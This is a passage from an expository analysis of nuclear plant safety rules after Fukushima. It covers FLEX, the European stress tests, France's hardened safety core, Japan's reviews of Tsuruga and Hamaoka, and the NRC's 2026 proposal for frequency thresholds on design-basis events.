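There is strong evidence that the FLEX equipment exists and that crews can set it up in time under planned conditions. By 2019, every operating plant had complied with the FLEX order and tested whether staff could complete the urgent steps before the calculated deadlines. Plants could test control room actions with timed simulator drills, and work outside the control room by walking through the steps at the actual locations.

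These tests are much less informative about a real disaster. In a walk-through, workers know what the exercise is about, the ground is dry, and nobody is worried about their family. During a blackout after an earthquake, they might have to clear roads and lay hoses in the dark while radiation rises at a neighboring reactor. The plans allow some extra time for this, but nobody can measure how much is needed.

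The guidance calls for drills only once every eight years, so a worker who joins just after one could wait almost that long for their first, although the rule separately requires training. In 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC for more realistic, hands-on practice with the guidelines for extreme accidents. The NRC regarded the rule's training requirement as an answer to that petition.

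No American plant had needed FLEX to get through a complete loss of AC power by the time the rule took effect. The closest real test of the idea was Fukushima Daiichi, where staff had days to run the improvised cables that helped save Unit 5 but only hours to get water from fire trucks into Unit 1, and the water arrived too late. This supports preparing connections and equipment in advance, but it also shows that FLEX depends heavily on the first phase, because portable equipment may not arrive in time if the steam-driven pump fails early.

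FLEX also lowers a plant's calculated risk, by an amount that depends on how often staff deploy it successfully. Suppose blackouts long enough to exhaust a plant's batteries occur once in 100,000 reactor-years. If staff deploy FLEX successfully nine times out of ten, such blackouts damage the core once in a million reactor-years. If they succeed only half the time, core damage occurs once in 200,000 reactor-years. Engineers have good data on how often diesel generators start, but very little on how often people succeed at this kind of work after a disaster.

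The NRC has used the expected benefit of FLEX to argue against further rules. It dropped the requirement for dose estimates partly on the grounds that FLEX had made accidents at several reactors less likely. This is sensible if the benefit is real, and owners had already installed the software. But overconfidence in FLEX could weaken the case for other protections.

The equipment does not have to meet the strict standards for safety-related equipment, which makes it cheaper and easier to replace. The spare set makes up for some of the lost reliability, but it does not help if a landslide blocks the road from the storage building or the connection points are under water.

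The national centers have a similar weakness. The Task Force accepted that several plants could share equipment, as long as a single event was unlikely to make them all need it at once. A severe solar storm could damage the grid across much of the country, leaving many plants in need of the same equipment. In another 2011 petition, Thomas Popik asked the NRC to ensure that used fuel pools could be refilled without anyone present during such an outage. The NRC replied in 2019 that the FLEX rule dealt with part of the problem by requiring plants to arrange for outside help, and that it was still considering the rest.

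## Responses in Europe and Japan after 2011

Two weeks after the tsunami, the leaders of the European Union's member states called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. In these reviews, which became known as the stress tests, national regulators asked plant owners how far an earthquake, flood or loss of power could exceed the design basis before it damaged the fuel. Japan later rewrote its design-basis rules and applied the new rules to plants that already had licenses.

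### A question about margins

A licensing review checks whether a plant can withstand the design-basis flood. In a stress test, the owner assumes increasingly high floods and reports what fails, in what order, and at what point operators can no longer prevent fuel damage.

Two plants designed for a 5-meter flood, each with a wall 5.2 meters high, can both pass the licensing test but have very different margins. If water that tops the wall at the first plant runs straight into a basement containing the main switchboards, the margin is only 20 centimeters, and the plant has a cliff edge just above its design flood. If the switchboards at the second plant are on a floor 9 meters up, its margin is 4 meters.

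Cliff edges can also depend on time. According to World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*, owners had to pay particular attention to moments such as when backup batteries run out, and to estimate how long operators would have before fuel damage became unavoidable. Owners also had to allow for damage the initiating event would probably do to other equipment.

On May 5, 2011, France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, ordered the owners of all French nuclear facilities to identify weak points and cliff-edge effects, with the first reports due by September 15 (ASN, 2011). European regulators agreed on a common specification for their own tests later in May, but these tests covered only power reactors. Owners reported to their national regulators in the autumn, and teams from other countries reviewed the national reports in early 2012.

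The tests had no pass mark. According to a question-and-answer page from EUbusiness (2011), there was no common figure for the extra margin because a single earthquake magnitude for all 143 reactors would have burdened plants in places where earthquakes are rare. This is a good reason not to set one magnitude for all of Europe, but regulators could still have required every plant to be, say, 50% stronger than its own design basis called for. Without such a requirement, a plant with a very small margin did not fail the tests, and its national regulator decided what to do about it.

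### The margin at Krško

The designers of the Krško plant in Slovenia assumed a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the published stress test results, the plant's owner estimated that core damage would become likely at about 0.8 g or more, roughly 2.7 times the design value.

Analysts typically make such an estimate by listing the equipment needed for each way of cooling the core and working out how much shaking each item can survive. A cooling method fails when its weakest item fails, but the core is safe as long as one method still works. If one method would fail at 0.6 g and another at 0.8 g, the plant's limit is 0.8 g, provided the two share no equipment.

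Krško's margin looks smaller against newer hazard estimates. A study completed in 2004 estimated the shaking expected about once in 10,000 years at 0.56 g, and 0.8 g is only about 1.4 times that figure. The plant was as strong as before, but seismologists now expected stronger shaking. These comparisons are approximate because the design value and the newer estimate refer to different depths in the ground. A stress test can therefore show fairly well how strong a plant is without establishing how likely the dangerous event is.

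### What the European reviewers found

The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which organized the peer review, was more satisfied with the checks of existing design bases than with the new margin estimates. ENSREG (2012) reported that countries differed significantly in how they assessed natural hazards, and that margins and cliff-edge effects were difficult to estimate. It recommended common European guidance.

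Almost every country required protection against at least the flood level expected once in 10,000 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. France calculated the once-in-1,000-year level and then added a margin or combined several hazards, because it did not trust statistics for rarer floods. Over 40 years, a plant has about a 4% chance of a once-in-1,000-year flood and a 0.4% chance of a once-in-10,000-year flood. The French margin may make up for the difference, but confirming this requires an estimate of the rarer flood. The reviewers also recommended that France estimate the frequency of earthquakes, which it had done at only three plants.

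Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests left out aging and faults in the original design. These omissions make the margin estimates less reliable, because a tank with corroded supports may fail under a much smaller load than the analysis assumes. But Greenpeace accepted that the tests could be useful if they exposed multiple failures with a common cause and led to better emergency water and power supplies. Many plant owners added such supplies.

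### Design extension conditions

The stress tests were a single review, but international bodies also developed permanent rules for a category between the design-basis accident and the accidents that designers ignore. The main text is the IAEA's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2012 and revised in 2016. It requires designers to consider design extension conditions, which are accidents that are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve additional failures. Designers choose these conditions using engineering judgment, conventional accident analysis and PRA.

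In 2014, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) added a similar requirement for existing reactors to its reference levels, the common minimum requirements that its members undertake to put into their national rules. Both organizations divide the conditions into those without fuel melting and those with fuel melting, which ÚJV Řež, a Czech nuclear research company, abbreviates as DEC-A and DEC-B.

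| | Design-basis accident | DEC-A | DEC-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Largest pipe breaks and one component fails | Station blackout, or failure to scram | Cooling fails and the core melts |
| What the designer must show | Fuel damage and doses stay within strict limits | Operators can prevent severe fuel damage | Containment limits the release |
| Assumptions | Deliberately pessimistic | Realistic, with uncertainties considered | Realistic, with uncertainties considered |
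| Extra single failure | Required | Generally not required | Generally not required |

For both DEC classes, designers may also rely on equipment that is not safety-related if they can show that it would work under the accident conditions. For DEC-B, the plant should perform well enough that any measures to protect the public, such as evacuation, can be limited in area and duration, and there should be enough time to carry them out.

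The choice of assumptions can determine whether a plant passes. Suppose a plant has a tank of water to cool the reactor during a blackout. The water lasts 12 hours under realistic assumptions, but only 10 if the analyst assumes 20% more decay heat than expected, as in the traditional pipe-break calculation. If the owner needs 11 hours to restore pumping, the plant passes only under the realistic assumptions.

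The easier test is reasonable because the accident already includes several failures, and adding pessimistic assumptions at every step could lead owners to buy expensive equipment for situations that will never occur. They can also mislead operators about how much time they have. But a realistic calculation has less hidden margin to absorb an analyst's mistake, so WENRA requires owners to check that a small change in conditions would not lead to severe fuel damage or, in DEC-B, to a large or early release.

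### Practical elimination

Some accidents would be so harmful that planning to limit their consequences is unrealistic. For example, if the containment bursts soon after the core melts, the authorities may not have time to evacuate people. The IAEA standard requires designers to "practically eliminate" early or large radioactive releases, either by making the conditions for such a release physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that those conditions are extremely unlikely.

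Hydrogen, for example, cannot burn in a containment filled with nitrogen, as long as air stays out. Designers rely on the second route for a core that melts while the reactor is at high pressure, which could spray molten fuel into the containment. They install dependable valves to lower the pressure first. Some new designs, including the French-developed EPR, have a core catcher, although the ACRS thought in 1966 that nobody knew enough to design one.

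Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), from a group of European environmental organizations, explains that designers cannot claim practical elimination solely because an accident's estimated frequency falls below a cut-off. An overlooked common cause could make that estimate far too low, but a regulator can also examine physical barriers and tested equipment. However, the second route, showing that an accident is "extremely unlikely", still requires the same kind of judgment that kept accidents off the original design-basis list.

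The obvious criticism of design extension conditions is that they still rely on a list of accidents chosen in advance by designers, even though the list is longer. The next serious accident may be a combination they did not choose. In a critical study of European plants, Greenpeace (2021) argued that Fukushima had shown it was wrong to exclude highly unlikely accidents. Design extension conditions only partly address that argument because they include only selected unlikely accidents.

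Supporters can reply that the specific accidents added matter less than the abilities plants need to handle them. As with FLEX, the ability to cool a core without AC power helps no matter what caused the power loss. The IAEA also requires connections for portable power and cooling equipment, which operators can use in many kinds of accident. Engineers cannot design for every possible combination of failures, so any analysis has to leave some out.

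This reply is persuasive for the loss of functions such as power and cooling, but weaker for external hazards, which can disable the new equipment along with the old. The IAEA addresses this by requiring extra margins for the items that ultimately prevent large or early releases, so that they can survive hazards more severe than the design basis. It does not specify how large these margins must be. In August 2025, the agency's staff proposed a full revision of the standard.

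### France's hardened safety core

After France's stress tests, the nuclear regulator ASN ordered the state-controlled utility EDF in 2012 to create a "hardened safety core" at every plant, and set more detailed requirements in 2014. The term refers to a limited set of equipment, not to the reactor core. This equipment must keep working in an extreme event, when the rest of the plant may be damaged. It includes a generator, a water supply, pumps, essential instruments and a protected emergency center.

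The hardened equipment must withstand shaking at least 50% stronger than that of the plant's design-basis earthquake and at least as strong as that expected once in 20,000 years. Local ground conditions can raise the requirement further. ASN also required protection against floods beyond the original design level. By concentrating on a small set of equipment, EDF avoided rebuilding whole plants to the higher standard.

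EDF has installed the hardened core in stages. It first added portable equipment and connection points, then a large diesel generator for each reactor, in a separate building protected against extreme hazards. The generators were due by the end of 2018, but because of construction problems, not every operating reactor had one until 2021. In 2019, starting with Tricastin 1, EDF began more difficult changes, such as adding a new system for cooling the containment after a core melt and a way to spread and cool molten fuel beneath the reactor vessel. It is making these changes during the ten-yearly reviews of its reactors, so the program will continue into the 2030s.

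The utility also created a rapid-response force, known by its French initials, FARN. About 300 trained people work from four regional bases with their own pumps, generators and vehicles. They are meant to reach any French plant within 12 hours and have their equipment working within 24. Because they come from outside, they can relieve plant staff who are exhausted, injured or cut off from their families.

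The French approach costs much more than the American one, which relies mainly on portable equipment. EDF's early estimate for its whole post-Fukushima program was about €10 billion for 58 reactors, or roughly €170 million each. The American industry's figure was more than $4 billion, or about $40 million per reactor. The French total covers more than backup power and cooling, so the gap for similar equipment would be smaller.

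The extra money buys equipment that is already connected. Operators can start a fixed generator without clearing a road or laying cables, and they can test it regularly enough to measure its reliability. Portable equipment is more flexible but, as with FLEX, harder to rely on after a disaster. Fixed equipment is open to common-cause failure, since a design fault in one French generator may be present in dozens. The case for fixed equipment is strong for the first few hours of an accident, when there is little time for outside help to arrive. Portable equipment is probably better for later needs that nobody can specify in advance, and France has both types.

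### Japan's 2013 rules

Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012. The NRA's new rules took effect in July 2013. Unlike NISA, the NRA could apply new requirements to already licensed plants, and owners had to pass a review under the new rules before restarting their reactors.

The rules required owners to consider the largest tsunami that could plausibly reach the site, even if it was larger than any on record, and to keep it out with measures such as seawalls and watertight doors. Owners also had to survey faults more thoroughly and recalculate the design-basis ground motion. Measures against severe accidents, which had been largely voluntary, became compulsory. These included backup power and water, and ways to prevent hydrogen explosions and protect the containment.

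Owners also had to build, by a later deadline, a separate facility from which staff could control a reactor after a terrorist attack. The NRA enforced that deadline, and Kyushu Electric Power shut down Sendai 1 in March 2020 because the facility was not ready, even though the reactor had passed its restart review. By 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

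Stricter rules have not ended arguments about how to calculate the earthquake hazard. In 2017, the NRA approved a ground-motion figure of 856 gal (about 0.87 g) for the Ohi 3 and 4 reactors, on the Sea of Japan coast. Residents sued because they thought the figure was too low. The dispute concerned a passage in the NRA's review guide about the scatter of past earthquakes around the average, according to Jiji Press' *規制委の設置許可は妥当＝「不合理認められず」*.

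Seismologists estimate an earthquake's size from the fault's dimensions using an average relationship, but individual earthquakes may be larger or smaller than the average. In December 2020, the Osaka District Court canceled the approval because the NRA had not considered whether to increase the estimate to account for this scatter. The Osaka High Court reversed the decision on May 28, 2026, finding that the guide did not require reviewers to consider such an increase and that the owner had allowed for scatter through cautious choices elsewhere in the calculation. The same fault can therefore produce different design values depending on where analysts make cautious choices, and a court can find the method reasonable without establishing that the design value is high enough.

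### Tsuruga 2 and the fault under the reactor

The NRA's review of Tsuruga 2 depended on whether safety-critical equipment sat on an active fault. The NRA's rules prohibit this because a seawall or stronger supports cannot protect a building if the ground beneath it splits. The rules generally treat a fault as active if it may have moved within about the last 120,000 to 130,000 years.

In May 2013, experts working for the NRA concluded that a fault under the reactor was active, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied to restart the reactor in 2015. The review took 27 meetings, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The NRA suspended the review because of doubts about the company's geological data, and resumed it in September 2023 after the company amended its application.

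The remaining dispute concerned a nearby fault called K. Reviewers asked whether K was active and whether it continued into D-1, a zone of crushed rock directly beneath the reactor building. In July 2024 they concluded that the company had not ruled out either possibility. The commissioners formally rejected the application on November 13, the first time the NRA had refused a restart.

The reviewers put the burden of proof on the company, so missing evidence counted against the reactor even though they had not proved that the ground would move. Almost the reverse happened before 2011, when TEPCO kept its reactors running while it studied uncertain tsunami estimates. With the reviewers' approach, Japan may permanently lose a reactor that would have been safe. That risk seems reasonable to accept when a fault lies directly under the building, because engineers have few ways to limit the damage.

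The company plans about two years of further surveys, ending in the 2027 fiscal year, before it submits a new application, according to Japan Energy Hub's *JAPC aims to complete first round of additional Tsuruga 2 surveys* (2025). In August 2026, a government earthquake panel placed an active fault that crosses the Tsuruga site in its highest risk class, according to am730's *日政府評估近畿活斷層活動 未來30年6.8級以上地震機率50至60%*. That class covers faults with at least a 3% chance of an earthquake within 30 years. The ranking makes it more important to determine whether K reaches the reactor, but does not resolve that question.

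### Hamaoka and the selected earthquake waves

The NRA rejected the owner's estimate at Tsuruga but accepted one at Hamaoka that the owner had manipulated. Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast, above the expected source of a very large earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and all its reactors have been shut down since 2011. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. In September 2023 the NRA approved a design-basis ground motion of 1,200 gal, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

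Seismologists cannot know exactly how a future earthquake will break a fault, so they simulate it many times with slightly different conditions. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced sets of 20 simulated waves and used the one closest to each set's average as the "representative wave". Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had instead chosen the representative wave first and then picked the other 19 to make it look average.

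Suppose that honest simulations would average 1,200 gal and that an engineer wants a result of 1,000. With enough simulations, some will come out near 1,000 by chance. The engineer selects one of these, then adds 19 others whose average is also about 1,000. A reviewer who checks the 20 waves will find that the selected one really is the closest to the average. The only way to discover the problem is to see the simulations that the engineer threw away. (These figures are invented and do not show how far Chubu's estimate was too low.)

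The committee confirmed improper conduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments but had insufficient records to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification began by about 2012 and that employees felt pressure from senior managers over delays in the restart. Whistleblowers raised concerns inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. The NRA began to investigate only after another whistleblower contacted it in February 2025, about 17 months after the NRA had approved the ground motion.

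AP (2026) reported that Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, called the conduct "outrageous" and "a serious challenge to safety regulation". It also showed a weakness in the review. The owner ran the simulations and chose which results to submit, and the regulator's experts did not detect the selection. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineering professor quoted in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), suggested that the company may not have properly checked such specialized work either. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring owners to keep every simulation and by repeating a sample of the calculations themselves.

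Some commentators think the regulator shares the blame. Ishii (石井), in the newspaper column *原発規制報道 国民の経済的負担からの検証も必要*, points out that the committee also recorded Chubu's view that the NRA had asked for protection against unrealistically large and unlikely ground motions. The committee accepted that a regulator might reasonably weigh such demands against their social cost. This is a fair argument for openly debating how rare an earthquake plant owners must plan for, but a poor defense of Chubu, which prevented that debate by hiding its disagreement in the data.

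Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw both applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It submitted the withdrawal documents later that month. On November 6, the economy ministry ordered the company to improve its management, and by November 26 Chubu had penalized 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. On December 1, Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's staff had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

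If Chubu applies again, the NRA will start its review from the beginning. The first attempt lasted more than ten years, and Jiji Press's *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* notes that Unit 3 is 39 years old and Unit 4 is 33. Japanese law lets owners extend a reactor's 60-year operating limit to make up for time spent in safety reviews, but not for shutdowns that were the owner's fault.

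## Defining the design basis by event frequency, 2012–2026

For half a century, American regulators excluded accidents that seemed too unlikely from the design basis, but they never set a frequency cutoff. In July 2026, the NRC proposed two. Events that start an accident less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would fall outside the design basis, and those that do so less than once in a million reactor-years would normally need no analysis.

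### The design-enhancement category

In February 2011, a month before the tsunami, the NRC's chairman asked Commissioner George Apostolakis to lead a Risk Management Task Force on how the agency should use risk in its rules over the longer term. Its report, *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150, April 2012), recommended that the NRC review the list of design-basis accidents against operating experience and modern PRA. It also recommended a new "design-enhancement" category for accidents that were not on the list but that plants should still have some protection against, such as station blackout.

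This category resembled the Near-Term Task Force's "extended design basis", except that Apostolakis's group would have let the NRC weigh costs and set different requirements for different sites.

When the commissioners turned down the Near-Term version in 2014, several preferred to wait for the follow-up to NUREG-2150. In that follow-up, the NRC's staff advised keeping the existing framework, and the commissioners agreed in March 2016. The NRC still had separate rules for particular accidents beyond the design basis, but no general method for deciding which accident to write a rule for next.

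### A list built from event sequences

Designers of new kinds of reactor had a more immediate problem, because the standard list of accidents describes large water-cooled plants. A reactor cooled by molten salt has no high-pressure water to flash into steam, so the pipe break at the center of the traditional method has little meaning for it. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort supported by the Department of Energy, developed a method for drawing up a list from a reactor's own PRA. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) first published the method in 2019 as NEI 18-04, *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development*. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233 in June 2020.

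The method sorts whole accident sequences, including the failures that follow the initiating event, by their average estimated frequency:

| Category | Frequency of the sequence per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least once in 100 |
| Design-basis event | Once in 100 to once in 10,000 |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million |

Event frequencies are expressed per plant-year because a plant may have several small reactors, and one event may damage more than one of them. If the uncertainty in a frequency estimate spans the boundary between two categories, the designer may have to assess the event sequence in both.

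The designer then plots each sequence on a chart of frequency against radiation dose at the site boundary, much as Farmer proposed in 1967. The target line allows a dose of 25 rem for a sequence expected once in 10,000 years and 750 rem for one expected once in 2 million years. Separate limits apply to the combined risk of all the sequences, which Farmer's line did not control.

Design-basis accidents come last, and the designer derives them from the design-basis events in three steps:

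1. The designer works out which functions, such as removing heat, must succeed to keep the doses from design-basis events within the target.
2. For each function, the designer chooses equipment that can perform it in all of those events. That equipment becomes safety-related.
3. The designer repeats each event on the assumption that only the safety-related equipment responds. The result is a design-basis accident, which must meet the traditional 25 rem limit under pessimistic assumptions.

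Suppose a helium-cooled reactor develops a leak once in 1,000 years. Electric fans normally carry away the heat, but the designer has classed only a passive cooling system as safety-related. The fans run in the design-basis event but are assumed to fail in the design-basis accident, even if the leak and the loss of the fans together would occur only once in a million years. The method uses frequency to choose the events it starts from, but keeps the older practice of assuming that equipment not classed as safety-related has failed.

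### Part 53

The NRC went further with Part 53, a voluntary set of licensing rules that it affirmed on March 25, 2026. Under the older rules, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) mostly complements other analysis. According to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*, Part 53 makes PRA central to deciding which equipment is safety-related and to planning for emergencies and security. The NRC expects the assessment to cover events inside the plant, external hazards, accidents that affect several reactor modules, and risks from unfamiliar fuels and coolants.

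Applicants also propose their own measures of total risk and the targets their designs should meet. This is reasonable because core damage frequency means little for a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in liquid salt. But it makes plants harder to compare, and the NRC has to judge the proposed measures and targets as well as the design. The NRC issued draft guidance on these measures in August 2026.

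### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposal

Neither method changed the rules for an applicant who used the ordinary licensing route in Parts 50 and 52. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, addressed those rules. It required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. Section 5(h) called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks".

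The NRC included its answer in a 553-page package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described it as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. The package would add general definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Part 50. The current rules use the first term to determine which equipment is safety-related but do not include criteria for choosing the events.

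The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454, and not in the regulation, so an applicant could justify a different method without asking for an exemption. The NRC's own safety advisers set out the guide's thresholds in a letter of July 24, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

| Initiating events per reactor-year | Category | Required analysis |
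|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design-basis event | Traditional pessimistic methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, with the main uncertainties evaluated |
| Less than 1 in a million | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the two upper categories, the frequency is the upper 95% confidence bound, meaning analysts are 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher. The guide also uses qualitative criteria to screen out some events.

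In the middle band, analysts may count on both ordinary and safety-related equipment. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, explains that analysts may assume all equipment works unless the initiating event disables it. But they must look for cliff-edge effects and show that the plant has adequate defense in depth and safety margins.

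Station blackout and failure to scram would stay in the middle category regardless of their frequency, because existing rules already cover them. The NRC had considered making such accidents design-basis events, but concluded from experience that plants could handle them adequately without the strictest treatment. Applicants would still have to calculate doses from a large release of fission products, using a calculation derived from the 1962 one.

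The package would also remove the specific requirement to analyze the ejection of a control rod from the core. Applicants could instead propose a different accident to test how the plant controls its chain reaction.

The definitions would apply to applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule takes effect. Owners of existing plants could adopt them voluntarily, and the NRC acknowledges that doing so could remove some events from consideration. As with the NRC's earlier risk-informed rules, owners would have little reason to adopt the definitions if they added work.

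The NRC published the proposal on July 16, 2026, and accepted comments until August 31. Officials had said in March that they would meet the order's November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In early August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. By September 1, the expected date had moved to February 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC had apparently not issued the final rule by late November.

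### When uncertainty decides the category

An event can belong in the design basis even if its mean estimated frequency is below the threshold, as long as the upper bound of the estimate is above it. Suppose analysts estimate that a valve failure will start an accident a mean of 5 times in 100,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound ten times the median. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the usual choice in PRA, the upper bound is about 19 in 100,000. That is almost twice the threshold, so the failure counts as a design-basis event.

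Now suppose further tests narrow the range so that the upper bound is only twice the median, while the average stays the same. The upper bound falls to about 9 in 100,000, and the failure moves to the middle band even though the valve itself hasn't changed. The incentive is sensible because a company that wants the easier analysis has to learn more about its equipment.

This protection is limited, however, because the upper bound of a lognormal distribution is never more than about 3.9 times the average, since a wider range also raises the average. An event with an average frequency below about once in 39,000 reactor-years will therefore fall below the design-basis band, no matter how uncertain the analysts are.

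Operating experience alone can rarely establish a low upper bound on an event's frequency. If an event has never happened in a given number of reactor-years, the upper bound is about three divided by that number, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. A bound of once in 10,000 reactor-years requires about 30,000 reactor-years without an event, but all the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000. A bound of once in a million would require 3 million. For a rare event at a new type of reactor, a "data-backed" frequency therefore has to come from data on parts and materials, combined in a model that depends on expert judgment.

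### Counting initiating events or whole sequences

NEI 18-04 classifies accidents by the frequency of the event sequence, while DG-1454 uses the frequency of the initiating event, so the two methods can put the same accident in different categories. An example is a station blackout, using figures from the 1980s, at a plant with a steam-driven pump that is assumed to fail once in 50 attempts.

| What has happened | Frequency per year | Category in NEI 18-04 | Treatment under DG-1454 |
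|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site power fails | Once in 10 | Anticipated occurrence | Design-basis event |
| Both generators then fail | Once in 4,000 | Design-basis event | Covered only because a separate blackout rule exists |
| The steam-driven pump also fails | Once in 200,000 | Beyond-design-basis event | No category of its own |

Under DG-1454, the loss of off-site power is analyzed strictly, but the single-failure criterion usually adds only one independent failure, so applicants don't have to estimate how often both backup generators would fail. This gap is small for existing water-cooled plants because the NRC learned about station blackout from experience and wrote a rule for it. A new type of reactor may have an equally dangerous pair of failures that no rule covers yet.

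The two documents differ in a similar way on rare initiating events. If an event occurs once in 50,000 years and the cooling system then has a one-in-ten chance of failing for an unrelated reason, the analyst may assume under DG-1454 that the cooling works. The combination occurs once in 500,000 years, which is frequent enough to need an assessment under NEI 18-04.

The NRC chose to count initiating events because counting sequences usually requires a full risk assessment or something similar, which applicants for a Part 50 construction permit do not need to have. There is also a safety argument for this choice. A designer who counts sequences can push an accident below the cutoff by claiming that the safety systems almost never fail, but that claim does not change the frequency of an initiating event.

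An event's classification can depend on how the designer defines the event. If a steam pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and a nearby valve sticks once in 20 attempts, the pipe break alone is clearly a design-basis event. A pipe break with a stuck valve happens once in 20,000 years and might fall in the middle band. DG-1454 limits when applicants can combine failures this way, and the ACRS asked the NRC to explain those limits more clearly.

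### Where Fukushima's flood would have landed

DG-1454 would not by itself have set a flood height for Fukushima Daiichi. The NRC treats natural hazards mainly as conditions that equipment must withstand, and uses separate guides to choose the design values for tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes. It is also updating its flood guide. Under the same package, reactors that could cause larger radiation doses if their safety equipment failed would have to withstand rarer hazards.

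TEPCO's 2006 trial study put the frequency of tsunamis above 10 meters at between once in 100,000 and once in a million years. If these were average estimates with lognormal uncertainty, even the higher one could not have reached the design-basis threshold, and the flood would have been a beyond-design-basis event under the frequency bands.

That would have been better than what happened. Analysts in the middle band have to look for cliff edges and cannot count on equipment that the event disables. If they had traced the floodwater into the basements, they would have found the switchboards there. However, the company would still have had to act on the analysis, and a slightly lower frequency estimate would have removed the need for it.

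The Jogan earthquake of 869 is evidence for a stricter category. One such tsunami in about 1,100 years, high enough to cover the seawater pumps but not to reach the main buildings, suggests a frequency of about once in 1,000 years, ten times the design-basis threshold of once in 10,000 years. A single event is weak evidence, but it would have been hard to argue that the upper bound on the frequency was below that threshold.

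Disagreement among experts is more difficult to handle. Before 2011, the dispute was over whether a large earthquake could happen in the part of the trench opposite the plant at all. Suppose that if it could, water would rise above 10 meters once in 1,000 years, and that if it could not, this would happen once in 10 million years. The result then depends on how much weight analysts give to the earthquake:

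| Weight given to the earthquake | Average frequency | 95% upper bound | Category by upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Design-basis event |
| 4% | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 10 million years | Not credible |

At a weight of 4%, the upper bound excludes the earthquake because analysts are more than 95% confident that it cannot happen. The average is still 40 times the one-in-a-million cutoff. An upper bound can therefore be less cautious than an average when a small group of experts believes in a serious danger that the others reject.

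A good reviewer would probably reject the second result. According to the ACRS, the lowest cutoff applies "with consideration of uncertainties", which leaves room for the kind of judgment that numerical thresholds are supposed to reduce. NEI 18-04 sorts events by average frequency first, so it would have kept the flood in its beyond-design-basis category.

### The case for the change

The NRC mainly argues that the inherited list of events does not suit new designs. The list's standard events come from large water-cooled reactors, so an applicant with a different design cannot easily tell which events matter or which equipment will need expensive safety-related treatment. A designer might pay to protect against an accident that is very unlikely in that reactor and give less attention to one specific to the design.

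DG-1454's numerical threshold also makes it easier to challenge the decision to leave an accident off the design-basis list. An expert can now argue that the accident's true frequency is above once in 10,000 years and ask to see the data, whereas under the old approach they had to dispute a judgment that it was "too unlikely". This does not fully answer Farmer's objection to sharp lines, but the middle band makes the line less abrupt, because an event just below the design-basis threshold still gets a realistic analysis.

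The NRC estimated that the whole package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million after discounting future savings at 7% a year. The frequency definitions account for only part of the savings, since the package also covers construction, quality assurance, emergency planning and other subjects.

These arguments are stronger for new reactor designs than for large water-cooled plants, where the existing list works reasonably well and decades of corrections have filled some of its gaps.

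### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package "at a high level" and called the general approach to thresholds viable. It thought the thresholds brought "welcome analytical discipline" to the treatment of frequency, but had reservations about how the method would work in practice.

DG-1454 sorts events by frequency alone, so an event that would release almost nothing gets the same category as an equally rare one that would force a city to evacuate. The committee suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, as NEI 18-04 does. This seems a clear improvement, since risk depends on both frequency and consequences, and the NRC has already accepted a method that uses both.

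The committee also found the terms confusing. "Design-basis event" would mean different things in Part 50 and NEI 18-04, with different cutoffs and ways of counting. The older term "design-basis accident" would remain undefined in Part 50. Two engineers could both call an accident beyond the design basis but have different requirements in mind.

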